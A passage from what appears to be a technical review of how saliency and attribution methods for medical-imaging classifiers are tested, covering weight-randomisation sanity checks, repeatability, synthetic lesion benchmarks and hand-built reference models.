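The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers counted the signs of the attributions. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar and a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated gradients by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the image itself when the baseline is black, so the product still looks like a bird even when the gradients are random.

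Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles a Guided Backpropagation map, and the edges often fall on the object that the network recognises. They trace the resemblance to how convolutional networks work, using the example of a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. This pattern of activity, and therefore the gradient, is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

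This matters for X-rays because signs of disease can appear as edges too. A pneumothorax often shows up as a thin line where the collapsed lung ends. An edge detector would mark that line, along with the ribs, regardless of what the classifier had learned. A radiologist who already knew the diagnosis could easily assume the classifier had relied on that line.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, took the weight test to radiology. They used 10,675 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, 2,379 of them positive, and 14,863 for pneumonia. For each disease they trained classifiers of two designs, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, which reached AUCs between 0.889 and 0.936. They then judged eight saliency methods by four criteria:

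- Localisation: the bright pixels fall inside the area that radiologists marked.
- Sensitivity: the map changes when random numbers replace the weights.
- Repeatability: a second network of the same design, trained separately, gives a similar map.
- Reproducibility: a network of the other design gives a similar map.

Every method failed at least one of the tests. For localisation, the team compared each method with a single picture used for every patient, the average of all the areas marked in the training and validation images. Only XRAI, which divides the image into regions and adds up integrated gradients within each, beat this average picture. XRAI scored 0.224 against the picture's 0.142 for pneumothorax, and 0.519 against 0.465 for pneumonia, on a scale where 1 means that every pixel inside the marked area ranks above every pixel outside. Networks trained to locate the disease scored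 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia.

The weight test needs a threshold because even unrelated maps from one method share some structure. To set it, the team averaged the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair made from two different X-rays. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps for the trained and the fully randomised network was below this average. SmoothGrad, in the table, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

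| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (threshold) | Pneumonia: SSIM (threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
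| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass |

XRAI, the best method at localisation, failed clearly for both diseases. Some of the other results are close to arbitrary. For pneumothorax, the plain gradient failed by 0.011, while Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and Guided Backpropagation by 0.004. These margins are much smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11. The results for the gradient and Guided Backpropagation are also the reverse of those on photographs. Guided Backpropagation's SSIM fell below the threshold only at the last step, when the bottom layer was randomised.

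Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the same four criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand, using networks trained to detect abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. Five of the six methods passed the weight test, and smoothed integrated gradients failed. In an earlier conference version, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023), only the gradient, integrated gradients and smoothed integrated gradients passed. Four of the six verdicts changed between versions, although both used the same image collection. No method met all four criteria in either version, so the overall conclusion seems solid, but one method's pass or fail on the weight test is weak evidence.

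### Faults in the weight test and attempts to repair them

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld explain why the result of the weight test depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit has nothing in it except the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the correct map for a random network may well highlight it too. If so, the two maps agree even though the method depends on the model. The task is a confounder in the causal sense, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

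They address this by choosing tasks in which the trained network has to rely on parts of the image that an untrained one would not. In one task, they erased the bottom half of the digit in a randomly chosen half of the images and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. With random weights, the map covered both photographs, but after training it covered only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect that even a carefully performed weight test is too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

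The similarity measures have a different problem, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, demonstrate with pure noise. Imagine a method that ignores the model and returns fresh random numbers every time. Its maps before and after randomisation are unrelated, so it gets an almost perfect score. One of the factors in SSIM shows why:

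(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For independent noise the covariance is zero, so the formula reduces to C divided by a larger number. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, so noise may explain part of the gradient methods' good results.

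The order in which researchers randomise the layers also matters. If they start at the output, the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the blank background of an image, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map must leave the background dark. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a group of channels with weaker signals contributes more than a group with stronger signals after randomisation. If the groups are the same size and the stronger signals are at least ten times as strong, that chance is at most about 3%.

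Some networks' outputs barely change when one layer is randomised. In a ResNet, a skip connection copies the signal past each small group of layers and adds it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should then stay nearly the same too, so it would score poorly on a test that gives higher scores for larger changes.

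These faults help explain a conflict between two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods on the weight test. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the regions each method highlighted with blurred patches, the network's output changed much more for these methods than for the gradient methods. They accept that blurring also creates unnatural images. They advise using the weight test only to decide whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

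The test can still find clear failures when used this way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the maps of several methods. SplitLRP's map after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with its original map, so it hardly depended on those layers.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. The smoothed version averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing, so that random variation mostly cancels out. The experiments also randomised the network from the input upwards, which leaves no trained layers at the bottom. Gradient methods did worse than before, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50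 to 0.46 on another. The smoothed test needs far more computation, and it is less informative about methods such as SmoothGrad that already average over noisy copies.

The other version does not compare pairs of maps. It measures how disorderly a map is by the entropy ξ of a histogram of its values, and calculates

score = (ξ after randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should be less orderly than the trained network's. Pure noise scores low because it is about as disorderly before randomisation as after. In the resulting rankings, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods, reversing the original finding. But the score uses a histogram, which ignores where in the image the values lie. If randomisation moved a bright patch from one lung to the other without changing its shape or brightness, the score would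 be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give similar results after slight disturbances to the images or weights and different results after severe ones. In all 16 comparisons, one of the two new versions had the highest average reliability. However, those averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and some of the differences were within the margin of error. Random attributions, which should always rank last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Every real method they tested changed to some degree when the weights changed, so all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, would pass a test that checked only whether the explanation changed.

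### What a pass establishes

Researchers now also run the weight test on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), the attention maps of one such network broke down as its blocks became random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations for another transformer and takes them as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

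That claim is stronger than the test supports. A low correlation shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, and the faulty method from the earlier linear example would also produce a low correlation.

Explanations can pass the randomisation test without being useful in practice. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the NIH collection of chest X-rays. Randomising only the final classification layer reduced the average rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps before and after to 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. Both passed the test, but the maps did not help to identify wrong predictions at other hospitals.

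There was also reason to doubt the transformer's maps. The researchers calculated how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest. By this measure, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well from case to case, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM's correlations with them were only 0.08 to 0.22. LIME and SHAP could still both be wrong, since both work by hiding parts of the image and may share the same errors. But the three methods cannot all describe the same model well, and the weight test did not reveal this.

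Explanations can also become more dependent on a model's weights without locating the disease any better. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks, two of them transformers, on two collections of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. Networks first trained on another large image collection generally predicted better, and their explanations depended more on the learned weights. But the explanations did not consistently fall more within the areas people had marked, although this alone does not make them wrong.

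### Repeating the explanation on a retrained model

Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by training a second Inception v3 network and comparing its saliency maps with those of the first. They set a minimum structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.5. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, at 0.176 and 0.270. XRAI also scored highest when they compared maps from Inception v3 with maps from DenseNet-121, at 0.487 and 0.754.

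They also compared the methods with pairs of networks trained to locate the disease, which scored 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. The only result above either score was XRAI's repeatability in pneumonia. The pneumothorax comparison is probably too strict. A pneumothorax covers on average 1.4% of the image in the collection that Cedro and Chlebus used, so two networks that outline it will both leave most of the image blank. SSIM counts these blank areas as identical, even if the outlines overlap poorly.

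Venkatesh and colleagues instead used agreement between radiologists as the standard, measuring overlap as the area two markings share divided by the total area they cover. Radiologists averaged 0.613. The saliency methods scored 0.427 to 0.551 between networks of the same design and 0.250 to 0.502 between networks of different designs. This comparison is more meaningful for a clinic because it relates disagreement between maps to the disagreement that already exists between clinicians.

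But a method can be highly repeatable without explaining the model. An edge detector is perfectly repeatable because it doesn't use the model at all. XRAI's results for pneumothorax suggest that it may have a similar problem. Its map for the trained network was more similar to its map for the randomised network (0.814) than to its map for a second trained network (0.643). XRAI starts by dividing the image into regions, which are the same whichever network it explains, so at least part of its stability probably comes from the X-ray. Repeatability is therefore evidence for a method only if the method also passes the weight test, and even then its explanations could be wrong in the same way for every network.

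Low repeatability is just as hard to interpret, because the retrained models may really differ. If two models disagree about a patient, identical explanations would be suspicious. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) examined clinical models retrained on the same data with only the random seed changed. The seed is the number that sets the starting weights and other chance choices in training. The same patient could get a different predicted risk from each model, and the spread was wider for neural networks than for logistic regression. Patients near a treatment threshold were the most likely to be placed above it by one model and below it by another.

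Feature rankings can change in the same way. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares SHAP feature rankings from 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and in the worst case it flipped about half the time. The figure rose to 37% when the patients or other cases used for testing also varied. A repeatability score can therefore reflect the choice of test cases as well as the models and the explanation method.

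Repeating an explanation with the same model and input tests the explanation method alone. LIME hides random sets of patches, so two runs on the same X-ray can give different explanations, and any difference must come from LIME. Another test is to make small changes to the input and check whether the saliency map changes along with the prediction. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* does this on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans, using a measure called prediction-saliency correlation. A method scores lower if its map changes while the prediction stays the same, or if the prediction changes and the map does not.

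If the model does have to be retrained, it helps to compare the similarity between runs with the similarity expected by chance. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) explains a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. Its method breaks the model's internal signals down into a dictionary of concepts and selects those that matter for each prediction. The researchers trained the explanation system with three seeds and measured how well the ranking of concepts from one run recovered the top 64 concepts from another. The score was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and random matching gives 0.07. When they kept the dictionary fixed and retrained only the part that selects concepts, the rank correlation between runs was 0.87. Much of the instability therefore seems to arise when the system learns its concepts, before it ranks them.

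## Synthetic patient data in which the informative features are known

A repeatable explanation can still be wrong, so researchers also test explanations on synthetic data. They choose which features will predict the outcome, generate cases in which they do, train a model on those cases, and compare its explanations with the chosen features. Chen and colleagues' leukaemia experiment used semi-synthetic data, which are made by inserting a known signal into real patient data.

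### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, started from MRI scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. They cut the scans into horizontal slices of 270 × 270 pixels and added three to five white spots to each slice at random places in the brain. The spots imitate white matter hyperintensities, small bright areas that become more common with age and in dementia. The spots were all round in half of the slices and all irregular in the other half, and the model had to classify each slice by the shape of its spots.

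To make the spots, the team smoothed random noise, converted it to black and white, and sorted the resulting blobs by compactness:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle has a compactness of 1. Blobs above 0.8 counted as round and blobs below 0.4 as irregular. A square scores 0.79, so it would have been discarded, while a rectangle six times as long as it is wide scores 0.38, so it would have counted as irregular.

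The model's task is to tell two shapes of lesion apart, so every slice contains lesions for an explanation to highlight. Detecting whether a brain has lesions at all would have been a more natural task, but half of the slices would then be healthy, and nobody could say which pixels a correct explanation of "healthy" should highlight.

The explanation score is a precision: if the lesions in a slice cover n pixels, it is the fraction of the explanation's n highest-ranked pixels that lie in a lesion. For example, if the lesions cover 400 pixels and 260 of the top 400 fall inside them, the score is 260/400, or 65%. A random map would score about 0.5%, because the lesions cover that share of the image's 72,900 pixels. A map that placed its top pixels at random within the brain would still score only about 1%.

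Quite different maps can score 0.65. With four lesions of 100 pixels each, a map may cover 65 pixels of each lesion, or all of two lesions, 60 pixels of the third and none of the fourth. The score also does not depend on how far the misplaced pixels are from the nearest lesion.

### Baselines, pre-training and the spread between slices

Because chance is so easy to beat, Oliveira and colleagues compare the explanations with three stronger baselines: the Sobel edge filter, the Laplace edge filter, and explanations of an untrained network that classifies only 50% of slices correctly. If an explanation of a trained network scores no better than these, its score is not evidence that the explanation reflects what the network learned. In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) review this benchmark and two related ones, and report that popular methods often do little or no better than random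 baselines and can do worse than edge filters.

The networks all had the same convolutional design but differed in their initial training. Some had first been trained to classify the everyday photographs in ImageNet, and others to tell men's brains from women's on MRI slices without lesions. The team then retrained them on the lesion task, adjusting only the first few layers in some cases and the whole network in others. All the networks except those with the least retraining reached more than 90% accuracy. The team calculated the explanation scores on the 2,371 test slices that every network had classified correctly.

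Networks first trained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately than those first trained on MRI slices, but when only the early layers were retrained, their explanations scored worse with every method. The difference was largest for Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Deconvolution, whose maps for these networks showed a regular grid over the whole brain. Because explanation scores also tended to rise with accuracy, the team then compared networks of similar accuracy. Those first trained on MRI slices had better explanations with every method.

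So the score depends on the network as well as on the explanation method. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that a network trained on photographs keeps features suited to cats and dogs, and that these features interfere with explanation methods that pass signals backwards through it. But such a network might also rely more on the background of the scan, which would make a map that highlights the background correct, and the precision score cannot distinguish this from a fault in the explanation method.

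For every method, the explanations also scored very well on some slices and very poorly on others, although all the predictions were right. A doctor interprets one patient's map, and a good average score for the method gives little assurance about that map.

### PatternLocal on the same scans

Gjølbye and colleagues used a smaller version of this benchmark, with 7,500 slices of 128 × 128 pixels, to test PatternLocal, their method for rejecting suppressor variables. They replaced the precision score with two others. The first, the earth mover's distance, is how far the importance in a map would have to move, on average, to cover the lesions evenly. They divide it by the longest distance in the image, so 0.10 means an average move of about 18 pixels, and lower is better. The second can be expressed as the share of the total importance that lies on the lesions.

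PatternLocal and LIME used patches of similar pixels here because there were only 2,500 training slices, each with 16,384 pixels. The table gives results for complete maps and for maps that keep only importance values above 0.9 (the maximum is 1).

| Method | Distance, complete map | On lesions, complete map | Distance, above 0.9 only | On lesions, above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
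| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 10% | 0.158 | 45% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 7% | 0.171 | 20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 7% | 0.167 | 20% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 5% | 0.276 | 0% |

On complete maps, PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters and every other method except LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the many patches of moderate importance, which add up even though a reader would ignore them. When only the highest values were kept, PatternLocal had the shortest distance. It kept an average of 2.5 patches per slice, and LIME kept 4.5.

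They consider the second comparison more realistic, and people do tend to look at the brightest spots. But it covers only one threshold, and the two scores rank the methods differently. Integrated gradients put 46% of its remaining importance on the lesions and PatternLocal only 17%, partly because a patch can be larger than the lesion inside it. The standard deviation for integrated gradients was 43 percentage points, so in some slices nearly all of its strongest pixels were on a lesion and in others almost none were. PatternLocal was more consistently close to the lesions, but not exact. The better method depends on whether a radiologist needs to be directed to a region or shown an outline.

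### Shapes in noise

The images in XAI-TRIS, the other benchmark on which Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal, show tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, instead of anatomy. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. In the simplest of the four tasks, a T in the upper left means one class and an L in the lower right means the other. The reference for this task includes both positions in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. In another task, every image contains both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in brightness. Of the remaining two tasks, one multiplies the shape with the background instead of adding it, and the other moves and rotates the shapes.

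Smoothing the noise creates suppressors, because pixels beside the shape then share noise with the pixels under it. In a small version of the matching task, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Explanations from every method except PatternLocal got worse. This is good evidence that suppressors caused the errors, because little else had changed.

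EXACT is a prototype public platform for running such benchmarks, including XAI-TRIS and the lesion scans. Researchers upload the code of an explanation method, and the platform scores it on test images whose references are hidden. Everyone has to explain the same trained models, so that a method can't rank higher because its developers trained a better classifier.

### Generated patient records

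Tables of numbers are easier to generate than images. Wilming and colleagues built each case from three components:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here y is the outcome (1 or −1), ρ is a random disturbance unrelated to y, η is further noise, and the λs set the strength of each component. The 64 features form an 8 × 8 grid. The pattern a determines which features the outcome affects (upper left and lower left), and d determines which the disturbance affects (upper left and upper right). A good model uses the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left, so the upper right is a suppressor. Recordings of brain activity can have this structure, for example when a sensor far from a seizure picks up the same interference as the sensor over the seizure.

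The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases at each of several signal strengths and measured how well each method ranked the informative features above the rest. With no signal, every method had an AUC of about 0.5, as expected. With a strong signal, the linear classifiers were almost always right. Pattern and FIRM then ranked the features almost perfectly, while LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave more importance to the upper right, which has no relation to the outcome, than to the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed.

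Because the reference in this experiment is the same for every case, a method that returned one fixed map for every patient could score very well. It would fail on the brain scans, where the lesions are in a different place each time. PatternNet, a version of Pattern for neural networks, scored among the best at explaining single cases, but its maps mostly reflected the training data as a whole and hardly resembled the cases they were meant to explain.

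In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated tables with reference feature importances for each row. Each row has 20 features, of which five or six determine which of three classes it belongs to. In the linear version, each class's score is a weighted sum of five features, and the row is assigned to the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The reference importance of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average. If two features have weights of 2 and 1, and a patient is 0.5 above average on the first and 1 above on the second, they are equally important. Two other versions use curved functions and products of features.

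The ranking of methods changed with the rule. LIME put 92% of the correct features in its top five on the linear task, more than any other method, but 37% in its top six on the task with products, where it came last. This is unsurprising, because LIME fits a linear model. So a method's score on one generated table is a poor guide to its score on another.

Simulation is especially useful for treatment effects, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Suppose researchers simulate outcomes for real intensive-care records. Without the drug, the risk of death is 20% for patients under 75 and 30% for older ones. The drug lowers that risk by 8 percentage points if the patient's lactate is high and by 2 points otherwise. Because the researchers set these rules, they know that, for the same patients, an explanation of untreated risk should be based on age, while an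 explanation of the drug's predicted benefit should be based on lactate and not age.

### When the trained model departs from the generator

In all these benchmarks, the reference explanation comes from the data generator, but the explanation being tested describes a trained model, which may have learned something else. A low score can therefore result from what the model learned rather than from a flaw in the explanation method.

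A model may need only some of the informative features. All the lesions in a slice of the MRI benchmark have the same type of shape, so a network could classify the slice by examining just one. If it used one of four equally large lesions, a perfectly faithful map would highlight only that lesion and score about 0.25. EXACT therefore includes a score that is 1 whenever all the importance lies on informative pixels, even if the map highlights only a few of them. Wilming and colleagues likewise use a score that hardly penalises a map for omitting informative features.

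A model may also use features that the generator made uninformative. In the MRI benchmark, the background shows through the lesions, so the surrounding tissue can help a network estimate what a lesion covers. In *EXACT*, Clark and colleagues say that models should ideally learn only the intended patterns but in practice also use suppressors. Some of the importance that these benchmarks count as false may therefore correctly describe which features the model uses.

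One method that Katakam tested multiplies each feature's distance from the average by the gradient of the network's score. On the linear task, the reference uses the same formula, so the two would agree perfectly if the network's score were the same as the generator's. Instead, the method gave 30% of the importance to the 15 noise features. The gradients for these features were not zero, so the network itself had become sensitive to noise. On the other two tasks, the network fitted every training label, including those that random noise had changed, and it may have used the noise features to memorise them.

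Katakam's proposed method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient to keep only the directions that matter most across the training data. This cuts the noise features' share of the attribution to 7%. Katakam counts this as a success, and it is one if explanations are judged by which features the generator made informative. But if the network does respond to the noise features, the filter hides a fault that a developer would want to know about.

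The usual safeguard, used by Katakam and by Oliveira and colleagues, is to require an accurate model and score explanations only on the cases it classifies correctly. Domeniconi and colleagues took further precautions with images of six geometric shapes. They drew the backgrounds for every shape from the same collection, used new backgrounds for testing, and trained networks to about 99% accuracy. They conclude that the networks classify the images by shape, and that any importance an explanation gives to the background is an error.

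This makes it unlikely that the background serves as a shortcut, but it does not rule out suppressors, which can make a model more accurate, as age did in the blood pressure example.

A more direct check is to measure what the trained model does. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a set of artificial bird pictures in which the species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. They remove one part, fill the gap with the background behind it, and take the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. The model's training set includes birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones it was trained on. These importance values remain a valid reference for testing explanations even if the model is inaccurate or relies on the wrong part.

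They also turned the birds' silhouettes into time series by following the outline and recording its distance from the centre. Removing a wing changes a known stretch of the series. RISE, which hides random stretches and records the model's output, scored 0.52 for overlap with the reference, where 1 is perfect. A version of SHAP that treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature scored 0.007. An ECG would pose the same difficulty, because a ten-second recording with 500 measurements per second has 5,000 values in each lead, and changing one of them would hardly affect any diagnosis.

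A reference measured on the model still depends on how researchers alter the input. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record the change in the output, which is close to calculating a gradient. As expected, the gradient method scored 0.98, while LIME came last with 0.56. A test that replaced each feature with its average might have ranked the methods differently.

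Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy. If a network can recognise a slice by any of its four round lesions, erasing just one makes that lesion appear unimportant. Researchers would have to erase the lesions in combination. The MRI benchmark would make this easy, since the original scan shows what was under each lesion, but a slice left with one or two lesions would be unlike any in the training set. Researchers could also write the model by hand instead of training it, so that they know which features it uses.

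### From artificial lesions to patients

A high score on the lesion benchmark may partly reflect the lesions' brightness. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in the third, it didn't appear at all. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the species.

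All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training accounted for only 2% to 3%. When the researchers reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, GradientSHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark, although the networks classified the recoded images about as well as the originals.

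The lesions in the MRI benchmark are white, and Oliveira and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. Both methods multiply gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which favours bright pixels. This may partly explain their lead in the table. Repeating the lesion test with the brightness reversed would show how much of that lead depends on the choice of baseline.

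Real white matter hyperintensities are also harder to see on the T1-weighted MRI scans that the benchmark uses. They are named for their brightness on T2-weighted scans, but on T1-weighted scans they usually look dark or do not stand out at all. The artificial lesions appear at random places in young, healthy brains, whereas patients with real ones are mostly older and often have other brain changes, such as shrinkage. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between round and irregular lesions has no direct physiological basis.

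Poor results are therefore more likely to carry over to patients than good ones. If a method cannot find conspicuous white spots that a network demonstrably uses, there is little reason to trust it to find a faint or diffuse disease. A method that does find the spots may still miss such a disease. Differences between methods on generated data may also not hold on real data. Katakam also compared the methods on two real datasets, about income and credit, by removing the features each method ranked highest and retraining the model. The methods were nearly tied, and AGOP-IxG, which had led on most measures with generated data, came last on one of the two datasets.

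The benchmark also cannot score explanations of a hospital's own classifier, because that classifier was not trained to sort white spots by shape. The hospital would have to train a second network, and Oliveira and colleagues' comparison of pre-training shows that the same explanation method can score differently on two networks even when the slices are identical.

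## Models whose reasoning is known: hand-built models and planted shortcuts

A network trained on generated data may not follow the importance scores built into the data, as *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) illustrates with a small example. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the model themselves. They can also train a model to use a particular feature, then add and remove the feature to confirm that the model uses it.

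### Models written by hand

In 2021, Riccardo Guidotti published a generator of artificial classifiers that follow explicit rules instead of learned weights. Suppose one labels a patient high-risk if their lactate is above 4 and they are over 75. Blood pressure is not in the rule, so an explanation that gives it importance is wrong about this classifier, even if blood pressure predicts the outcome in the data. Miró-Nicolau, Guidotti and colleagues point out that this approach can only test methods that need just the model's inputs and outputs, such as LIME and SHAP. It can't test Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, because a rule has no layers or useful gradients.

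Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to neural networks in *XAI-Units*. They borrow the unit test from software engineering, where programmers check one small piece of a program at a time. Most of their tests for tabular data pair a generated dataset with a small network whose weights they set by hand to produce a single kind of behaviour. The simplest network returns a weighted sum of its inputs, and all the methods they tried explained it almost perfectly.

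Such tests are good at finding faults in software. In one test, some features raise the score of every class by the same amount, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a popular software library, applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

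### Attribution for two interacting lab results

Another test in XAI-Units has a yes-or-no feature that changes the weight of a numerical one. As a medical example, take a risk score that depends on lactate and on whether a blood culture has grown bacteria. Let x be the patient's lactate above normal, and let c be 1 for a positive culture and 0 for a negative one:

score = 2x if c = 0

score = 5x if c = 1

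A patient with x = 3 and a positive culture scores 15. With normal lactate and a negative culture, the same patient would score 0. How many of the 15 points should an explanation credit to the culture?

Lee and colleagues compute their reference by resetting lactate first. This lowers the score from 15 to 0, and resetting the culture afterwards changes nothing, so lactate gets 15 and the culture gets 0. If we reset the culture first, the score falls from 15 to 6, and resetting lactate removes the remaining 6. The Shapley value averages the results from the two orders. Under Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' definition, we remove each feature separately from the complete record.

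| Definition of the correct attribution | Lactate | Blood culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset lactate first (the XAI-Units reference) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Reset the culture first | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Remove each feature separately | 15 | 9 | 24 |

All four rows describe the same fully known formula. XAI-Units uses the order in the second row for a different test, in which a yes-or-no feature cancels a numerical one. Its clinical example is a normal temperature, which is no longer reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug for fever. So when SHAP scores badly on the interaction test, it may have calculated the Shapley value correctly, but the test scores it against a different quantity.

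Integrated gradients matched the reference exactly on the handcrafted network for the interaction test. But a network that computed x × (2 + 3c) would give every possible patient the same score as the formula above, and integrated gradients would credit 10.5 to lactate and 4.5 to the culture. The method adds up gradients at culture results between negative and positive. No patient can have such a result, so two networks can differ there while agreeing on every real case. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on the interaction task instead of handcrafting them, the mean squared error of integrated gradients rose from 0 to 0.084, while that of a sampled version of the Shapley value stayed at about 0.07.

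The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Lee and colleagues argue that a heart rate of zero should get a non-zero attribution, because it means the heart has stopped. But their formula for the reference replaces the feature with a baseline of zero. This leaves a heart rate of zero unchanged, so it gets no attribution.

### Trained networks with controlled rules

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) controls the reasoning of image classifiers through their training data. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64 × 64 pixel images that can contain a white letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box, each in a random place. These objects can appear in twelve combinations. The researchers label each combination according to a rule and train a network on the images. They then test the network on new images of every combination, including pairs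 that differ in a single object, to check that it follows the rule.

Two of the seven rules are simple, such as answering yes if the large box is present. The other five involve several objects. One of them uses the small box if the large box is present and the letter if the large box is absent. Similarly, a chest X-ray classifier could rely on a hospital token when the image has one and on the lungs only when it doesn't.

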